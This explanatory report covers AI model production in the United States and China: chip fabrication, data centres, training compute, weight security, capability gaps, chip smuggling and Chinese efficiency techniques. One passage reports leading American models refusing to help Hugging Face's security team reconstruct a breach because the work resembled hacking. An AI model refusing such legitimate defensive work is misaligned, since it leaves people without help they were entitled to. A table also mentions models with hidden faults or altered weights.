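# AI Model Production in China and the United States and the Security of the Data Centres and Chip Factories Behind It

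## What goes into making an AI model, and what can be attacked?

The AI model behind a chatbot or coding assistant is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. A company produces the weights by running a training program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It then runs the finished model on more of these chips to answer users. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and both governments treat AI chips as a strategic technology. Their competition has raised the question of whether the data centres and chip factories behind the models are becoming more attractive to spies and saboteurs. Each stage of production has different things to steal or sabotage.

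### From design file to server rack

The chain starts with a chip designer such as Nvidia, Google, AMD or Huawei. Its engineers decide what the chip should do, write an abstract model of its logic, and use specialised software to turn that model into a blueprint of the physical circuit. They can also license ready-made design blocks from other firms. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The designer then sends files describing the chip's exact layout to a fabrication plant, or fab.

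The layout becomes a set of photomasks, which work like stencils. Machines in the fab coat a silicon wafer, usually 300 millimetres across, with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a mask, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this with other masks and materials to build up the chip in layers. The process takes hundreds of steps, and at many of them a contaminant or a badly set machine can spoil the chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest features. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Huawei's Ascend chips are made in a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted the company's access to TSMC.

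A processor also needs memory to hold the data it is working on. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and specialised type, is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. TSMC mounts the memory next to the processor in a single package, and the finished part is then tested at extreme temperatures and voltages. Production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps. Memory was probably the slowest in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a stoppage at a memory plant could have held back finished chips even if TSMC's lines were running normally.

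Manufacturers then build the chips into servers and the servers into racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. It stands just over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre.

### The data centre

That density of power explains most of what distinguishes an AI data centre. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that OpenAI's Stargate complex in Abilene, Texas, requires $32 billion for construction and computing equipment, a few thousand construction workers, around two years of building, and enough electricity for the population of Seattle. Vetting thousands of workers from many firms is hard, and hiding the site is harder because the cooling equipment stands outdoors and shows up in satellite images.

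Air cannot carry heat away from such racks fast enough, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes its heat to water. Large chillers outside then release that heat into the atmosphere. Electricity comes from the grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, usually with diesel generators as backup. The plans for one data centre in Project Rainier, which Amazon and Anthropic are developing, include 238 diesel generators. Diesel is only a short-term remedy because, at gigawatt scale, a few hours of running can reach the pollution threshold that triggers heavy US permitting requirements.

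More than half of the power capacity of AI data centres serves equipment other than the chips. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI data centre capacity at about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, of which the chips' rated draw made up 11.8. The rest went to cooling, networking and other equipment. An attacker trying to stop a site could therefore target a lot of equipment besides the chips, much of it ordinary industrial machinery.

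During training, GPUs must continuously share data with one another over a network of fibre-optic cables, and a network failure can leave thousands of functional chips idle.

### Training, and how to count it

A model's weights are useless when training starts. The training program feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about four tokens for every three words), and the model predicts each next token. The program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Pre-training does this over an enormous general collection of text. Post-training then uses chosen examples or rewards for good answers to teach the model to follow instructions and handle particular kinds of task. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens, in runs of more than 100 days.

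Compute, the computing power that all this uses, is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

**C = 6 × N × D**

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (also called weights) active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. OpenAI researchers Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues introduced the approximation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

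The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction, the program multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. To learn from the error, the program then works backwards through the network, calculating how the error depends on each parameter and on the numbers that came in from the layer before, so that it can correct earlier layers too. Each of these two calculations takes another two operations, for six in all. Running a finished model requires only the prediction step, or about two operations per parameter per token, according to the online guide *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*.

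The word "active" matters because many current models use a design called mixture of experts, in which a routing mechanism sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, therefore counts the shared parameters plus those of the selected experts. For a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any given token, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If all 600 billion parameters were active for every token, training would take fifteen times as much compute, but the file of weights would be the same size.

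Training the invented model would take about five weeks on 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the chip probably used to train GPT-4. An A100 can perform about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of the chips' peak speed, because chips wait for memory and for each other. The five-week figure assumes 40 per cent. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, about 140 times as many as the invented model.

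The rule covers only one training run, not the experiments that led up to it. It also ignores the work of relating each token to the others in the passage, which was small for the 1,024-token passages Kaplan and colleagues used but grows with length. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, keeps the factor of 6 and adds a term for this work.

A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish N or D for several of their largest models. Researchers then have to estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, or even from the model's test scores. Epoch AI's guide to its methods, *Estimation*, gives the group's most speculative figures, such as the one for GPT-4, an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction. Comparisons of American and Chinese training compute are therefore uncertain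 too.

Counting chips requires another unit, because a million of one type may do far more work than a million of another. The H100-equivalent expresses any collection of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The major designers had supplied about 17.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

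These are specifications on paper, and real performance also depends on memory and the links between chips. A November 2026 analysis that accounted for both, listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, found that capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

### The finished weights

Running a trained model for users is called inference. The operator loads the weights into the memory of many chips, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each answer takes little energy, but there are so many that within months inference can use more energy than training did. Inference also makes the weights harder to guard, because they have to be available around the clock to machines that take requests from the internet.

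RAND (2024), an American research organisation, regards the weights as the most valuable part of a model and grades their protection on a five-step scale (SL1 to SL5). The weights are the product of the compute, data and research that went into the model. A thief who has them needs only the architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and enough chips to run the model. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens.

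The size of a model's weights helps defenders, because a large transfer is easier to notice or block than a small one. Stanford HAI gives Grok 4 as having 3 trillion parameters, which would fill three terabytes at one byte per parameter. The architecture lacks this protection because an engineer can memorise it. The same is largely true of algorithmic insight, the know-how about designing and training models that lets a developer get more from the same compute. Many employees need this know-how for their daily work, and it may stay valuable longer than the weights because a rival can also apply it to the next model.

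All this concerns closed weights, which the developer keeps to itself while selling access through an app or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, under a licence that may set limits, such as a ban on commercial use. RAND notes that guarding particular copies is pointless once the developer has published the weights. The developer can still keep other things secret, such as the training code. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025 (models that Epoch AI lists for their advance, influence or historical importance), 45 were available through an API, and 80 came without their training code.

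### Theft, corruption and stoppage

Information security has standard terms for what an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means that only the people entitled to protected information can access it. Integrity means that a chip, a dataset or a model is what its makers intended and nobody has secretly altered it. Availability means that a system or a factory works when its owner needs it.

Espionage means secretly obtaining protected information, and is an attack on confidentiality. Sabotage means deliberately disabling, delaying or corrupting equipment, data or a model, and is an attack on integrity or availability. A chiller that breaks down through neglect can also stop a data centre, but that is an accident, not sabotage.

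Intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system or a site, whatever the purpose. It often precedes theft or sabotage, and a defender who finds an intruder may not be able to tell which was planned. Both can also happen without intrusion. An employee authorised to read a document can pass it to a foreign government, and a saboteur can cut a power line outside the site.

The value of a theft depends on what else the thief has. Stolen weights are a finished product, but making chips from a stolen design still takes a fab, its machines and people who know how to run them, which few companies have. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* distinguishes explicit knowledge, which a company can acquire by research, licensing, reverse engineering or theft, from the talent and know-how of experienced staff. Know-how is much harder to steal, short of hiring the people who have it.

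Corruption is the hardest of these harms to notice because whatever was altered may still work. Designers simulate their circuits and manufacturers test finished chips, but mainly to find mistakes, and a deliberate change could be designed to pass these checks. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, but someone could still pass off an altered copy as the original.

A stoppage is obvious by comparison, and its effects depend on where it happens. When a data centre goes offline, its users may notice within seconds, while a training run can usually resume from its last saved state. A stoppage at a fab or memory plant takes longer to have an effect but affects more companies, because many of them buy from the same few suppliers.

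| Stage | Main assets | If stolen | If corrupted | If stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Design files, licensed blocks | Rival learns the design but still needs a fab | Flaw in every chip made from the files | Next generation of chips comes late |
| Fabrication | Photomasks, machines, process knowledge | Rival's own development speeds up | Spoiled wafers or unreliable chips | Shortage for all the fab's customers |
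| Memory and packaging | HBM, packaging lines | Rival gains ground on a scarce part | Chips that fail early or miscalculate | Finished processors wait for parts |
| Servers | Boards, built-in software | Modest gain; buyers can already inspect the hardware | Same weakness at many sites | New data centres open late |
| Data centre | Power, cooling, network | Site plans that help a later attack | False readings, damaged equipment | Training and inference both halt |
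| Training | Data, code, algorithmic insight | Rival gets more from the same compute | Model with hidden faults | Lost chip time, later release |
| Weights | The model file | Rival can run the model | Altered behaviour wherever the file runs | Little harm if backups survive |
| Inference | Serving systems, user data | Users' private material exposed | Wrong or manipulated answers | Users lose the service |

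## How much do China and the United States produce, and how close are they?

American developers released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers released 30, according to Stanford HAI. South Korea came third with 5. The best Chinese models usually trail the best American ones by less than a year, although the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. All these figures depend heavily on what is counted.

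### Models and companies

Both countries released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. The world total rose from 37 in 2018 to 119 in 2023, then fell to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Uploads to Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models and datasets, are a looser measure of output, and they have tripled since 2023. Many of these uploads are adapted copies of existing models, so the increase reflects the number of people working with AI more than the number advancing it.

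The recent fall may also shrink as Epoch AI's staff continue to add older models to the list. One way a model can qualify is by being highly cited, and Stanford HAI used the list as it stood on 12 February 2026, when papers from late 2025 had had little time to collect citations.

A model counts as Chinese if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution in China, so some models count for two countries. The totals give minor and major releases equal weight. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had 7, although Anthropic's best model that year scored higher than Alibaba's on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

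The United States also has more AI companies. It had 13,725 in September 2025 and China had 6,003, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese state institute (Tong, 2026, *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says*). China leads in research papers, citations and patents granted. It produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

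### Users, revenue and American customers

Chinese AI products are widely used. Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, had 172 million monthly users in December 2025 (Caixin Global, 2025). *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports 345 million by September 2026. Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from around 100 billion at the start of 2024, according to the head of China's National Data Administration, cited by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026). Some of this growth may come from longer tasks, because a model working as an agent uses far more tokens than one answering a short question.

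China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much revenue from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Those two companies also dominate at home, taking 89 per cent of the nearly $80 billion a year that 34 leading AI start-ups bring in, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. Developers in both countries are losing money. Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about twelve times its revenue of 191 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together burn through more than $30 billion a year.

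Chinese revenue is low partly because developers give their models away. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights and charge much less than American rivals for access to their own servers. A company that runs the weights on its own machines may pay the developer nothing. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, leaves open whether this is a strategy or a way to cope with limited resources. The commission sees it as a bid to win through wide adoption rather than one breakthrough model.

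Some of that adoption is in the United States, where start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were using Chinese models by July 2026 to hold down their AI bills (Fortune, 2026). In a report published on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users and called the trend a security risk (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

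These examples do not show how common the practice is, and the best available figure is indirect. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, found that 6.1 per cent of its customers who spent money on AI in July 2026 paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 per cent in January (Fortune, 2026). The figure includes customers who used only non-Chinese models on those platforms, and it leaves out companies that run downloaded weights themselves.

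Chinese models attract users for reasons besides price. After intruders broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its security team asked leading American models to help reconstruct the attack, but they refused because the work resembled hacking. The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, according to *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026).

### Three measures of the gap

The smallest estimate of the gap in ability comes from Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. The percentage is a poor measure of the lead because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. The leading models scored around 1,500, so the gap was about 40 points. On Arena's scale, which works like a chess rating, a 40-point lead means the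 American model would win about 56 per cent of votes between the two, excluding ties.

Votes on everyday questions are a weak test of how well models do the hardest work, because two models may both write a good email, and a voter may prefer the friendlier answer to the more accurate one. Epoch AI instead combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

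The scores behind that average are uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3 from that April. But the published range for Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 153.2, which includes the 152.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored in December.

### The government's test of DeepSeek V4

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. To combine nine benchmarks into one score, CAISI borrowed a method from exam scoring that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together:

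**p = σ(θ − δ)**, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e raised to the power θ − δ, so a model has an even chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty. If two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which then depends only on the difference in their abilities.

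CAISI scores models on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). Given the margins of error on both scores, the ratio is between roughly 10 and 16.

The models look closer on easy tests than on hard ones. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 has a 50 per cent chance of success, the formula gives GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. Where DeepSeek V4 has a 90 per cent chance, GPT-5.5 has about 99 per cent, a difference that an ordinary user would hardly notice.

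| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Advanced science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
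| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek's own report gives a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks the company chose, V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. One possible reason is that questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, or that developers tune their models to well-known tests. V4 did badly on the two non-public sets of questions that CAISI used: PortBench, which CAISI staff wrote, and a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation.

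Outsiders cannot check whether the questions in private tests are fair, and CAISI, which ran these tests, belongs to one of the two competing governments. CAISI partly answers this objection. It says it chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced the company's published GPQA-Diamond result to rule out a faulty installation. The hacking test, where V4 did worst, draws on challenges from a university's training platform, so the gap does not depend only on private questions.

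Even when the tests are fixed in advance, the overall ranking depends on how much each one counts. CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects, and two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, are among DeepSeek V4's weakest. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, including all three in mathematics, yet finished 199 points below it overall. A ranking based mainly on mathematics would put V4 above Opus 4.6, but the hacking result matters more for the security of data centres.

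CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to Epoch AI's seven and well within Epoch AI's range. Arena's result differs because it measures which answers people prefer. A lag in months also doesn't show how fast the leading models are improving. GPT-5.5 scored 261 points more than Opus 4.6, which was only about two months older. After a jump like that, a rival can be the same number of months behind but much further behind in ability.

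CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and cost, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

### The models of late 2026

Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Independent evaluators ranked it third on a leading capability index at launch, behind two American systems, as Cain reports. A ranking gives no distance, however, and the American companies soon moved on. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous best, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. Epoch AI published both results that month, in *The Epoch Brief*, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

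Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model released on 1 December, on two coding tests, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026). Ergo is well short of the American frontier, so the result does not show how close K3.1 Pro is to Fable 5.2. Dan Wang, writing on 12 November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months. All these comparisons exclude unreleased models that the laboratories keep for their own use.

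### Who has the chips?

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI estimated from customs records and production data that about 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. These shares imply a ratio of about seven to one, the same as Wang's figure. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the ratio at nine to one.

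China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of June 2026, 177 per cent more than a year earlier, according to official figures reported in ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. The total equals about 1.1 million H100s if it refers to 8-bit operations, or about 2.2 million if it refers to 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from the demand for AI services. A colleague working from supply reached nearly the same number, and the two compared results only after finishing.

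Buildings and electricity limit China less than chips do. Everlyn and colleagues put the capacity of all data centres, including those that do no AI work, at more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, little more than twice as much. Their survey also found that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15, so the public data are poor.

Chinese-made chips are not filling the gap quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

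*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the campus's roofs in satellite images and worked out how much heat, and therefore how much computing equipment, the units could handle. They identified which buildings were running from blurred fan blades and water vapour, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

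Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 1.11 million, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* profile. Horinger therefore has about 7 per cent of its capacity, or between 3 and 13 per cent across the range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* profile lists 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment, which is 18 per cent of Colossus 2's 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt because Nvidia's chips are more efficient.

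Horinger is probably not China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* profile puts another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, at 123,000 H100-equivalents. That is 11 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power, so an attack that stopped the American site would idle about nine times as much computing power as one that stopped Ulanqab.

### Smuggled and rented chips

US export controls bar the sale of many advanced chips to China, so some are smuggled in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of China's total AI compute. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

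The estimate combines two lines of evidence. One uses indictments and press investigations to trace chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and gives a median of about 530,000 chips. The other uses the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each sells, and gives about 700,000. Selling these chips is legal inside China, which makes the sellers easier for journalists to find.

Specific allegations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Courts have not yet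 tested most of the allegations, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips reached China.

The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find between 10 and 80 per cent of it. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million, is broadly similar to Epoch AI's. However, both build on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would be. Trade records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

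Chinese companies can also rent chips located abroad, which US rules generally allowed when Epoch AI made its estimate in April 2026. Most counts, including Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, list rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so China's use of them is easy to miss. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. It also cites a ChinaTalk estimate of about 1 million, which would raise the compute available to China by at least 80 per cent. Adding 80 per cent to China's tenth of the world's compute would cut the American advantage from about seven to one to about four to one, though this rough calculation ignores the chips that American companies use abroad.

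Rented access was growing fast until recently. A forecast reported in October projected that it would rise from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (ServerNews, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that two weeks later Nvidia moved to restrict Chinese customers' overseas rentals by setting its cloud partners a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers. By then, the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million.

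## How have Chinese developers cut the compute and cost of building models?

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, released a model that it rated as roughly equal to the leading closed models at the time. It put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, compared with the $78 million reported for GPT-4. The savings are real, and other Chinese developers have since added to them, but DeepSeek's figure leaves out much of the cost of building a model.

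Under the rule C = 6 × N × D, a developer can save compute by using fewer parameters for each token or by getting the model to learn more from each token. It can also save money by getting more operations out of every chip-hour. Each of the main techniques does one of these three things, and some save far more when the model runs than when it trains.

### Using part of the model for each token

In each layer of a language model, attention relates each token to the ones before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts replace the feed-forward network. For each token, the router scores all the experts, selects the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those that scored higher.

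DeepSeek's 2024 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each token therefore takes about an eighteenth of the operations it would take if the model used every parameter. The true saving is smaller, because a model that used all 671 billion would learn more from the same text.

While designing Kimi K2, its 2025 model, Moonshot compared how much compute different designs needed to reach the same error in predicting text they had not been trained on. Designs with 8, 16 and 32 experts for every active one needed 1.69, 1.39 and 1.15 times as much compute as a design with 48, according to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese walk-through of the K2 report. Doubling the number of experts for every active one therefore saves less than a fifth of the compute, and the extra experts take up memory on more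 chips.

A router also tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then improve and attract more, while the neglected ones stop learning. DeepSeek-V3's training program adds an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers that number by a small fixed amount for overloaded experts and raises it by the same amount for underloaded ones. Fixed adjustments were too crude for Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 model, which has 896 experts in each layer and uses 16 of them for each token. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that Moonshot calculates each expert's correction directly from the latest batch of scores.

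### Compressing what the model has read

Attention uses more memory as a text gets longer, and more computation for each new token. For every token already processed, the model's key-value cache stores a key, which is used to determine when that token is relevant, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The model compares each new token with all the stored keys and combines the values whose keys match best.

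DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses each token's keys and values into one short list of numbers and reconstructs them when needed. Kimi K3 uses this method in a quarter of its layers, where it makes the cache of keys and values more than 40 times smaller.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further by merging the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers then use only the most relevant merged entries, a method called sparse attention. Other layers merge entries far more heavily and use all the merged entries. On a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations per token and 10 per cent of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed.

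Moonshot uses Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang et al. (2025) introduced in a smaller model, to replace the cache that grows with each token with a table of fixed size. For each token, the model weakens the table's old contents, removes whatever the new key would already retrieve, and adds the new information. A fixed-size table cannot reliably return an exact word from much earlier in the text, so every fourth layer of K3 keeps full attention.

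Over several generations, DeepSeek has cut the cache its models need per token by a factor of 437, from its first model to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which needs 890 bytes. A million tokens now take up about 0.9 gigabytes. With the first model's design, they would have needed about 390 gigabytes, nearly the whole memory of five H100s.

These savings come mainly from running models rather than training them, because pre-training mostly uses much shorter passages, in which attention is a small part of the computation. Later training on long tasks does need less compute, and Moonshot can run an experiment with million-token texts on a few hundred GPUs.

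Moonshot accepted a slightly worse model for the same reason. Its K2 model has 64 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism), half as many as DeepSeek-V3. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) notes that doubling the number of heads would have cut the prediction error by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, but raised the operations needed to run the model on 128,000 tokens by 83 per cent.

### Shorter numbers and better optimisers

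Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory it takes and roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, but rounding errors can build up over months of training. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's heavy multiplication and longer ones for steps more sensitive to rounding. It says it was the first to show that this works on an extremely large model.

DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 both use 4-bit numbers for their experts' weights, but their developers introduced them only after pre-training, so the savings come mainly when the models are run. On current chips, the format reduces memory use more than running time, because multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit ones. K3's weights would fill 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Shrinking a closed model this way also makes the file quicker to steal.

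An optimiser is the procedure that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. The usual choice, AdamW, adjusts the size of the change for each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, adjusts a whole block of weights together and evens out the change so that a few strong patterns do not dominate it. Moonshot's researchers estimated in early 2025 that Muon needs about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same result.

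Muon can make some attention scores grow out of control in very large models. InfoQ (2025) reports that Moonshot's version for K2 scales down the weights responsible whenever a score passes 100, and that the company found in tests that this did not slow learning. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in its error. A spike can force a developer to return to an earlier saved copy of the model and lose the chip time used since then.

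### Keeping the chips busy

A large model's experts are spread over many chips. In every layer, each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back, and a chip waiting for data costs as much per hour as a working one. DeepSeek-V3's training program has each chip compute on one batch of tokens while data for another is in transit. DeepSeek reports that nearly all of the communication overlapped with computation in this way. The method was particularly useful because the company trained on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips.

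Uneven work also causes delays, because the other chips must wait for the one with the most tokens. K3's software copies busy experts onto less busy chips at every step, so each chip processes exactly the same number of tokens. K3 also halves the length of the lists of numbers it sends to most of its experts.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives:

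**C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which needed 3.7 days for each trillion tokens. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training 5,000. The cost follows from an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

**2.788 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million**

The compute DeepSeek reported for V3 is plausible, though some observers have doubted its numbers. Dividing the operations by the pre-training time gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. That is about 35 per cent of an H100's top 16-bit speed, and about half that share of its top 8-bit speed. The 16-bit figure is typical of large training runs, so DeepSeek would not have needed a secret stock of chips to train V3 in the time it reported.

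The dispute over the true cost is mostly about what to include. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, data collection, any failed runs and the cost of serving users. V3 got some of its reasoning ability from DeepSeek's own R1 models, and the 5,000 hours of post-training do not include the work of building those models.

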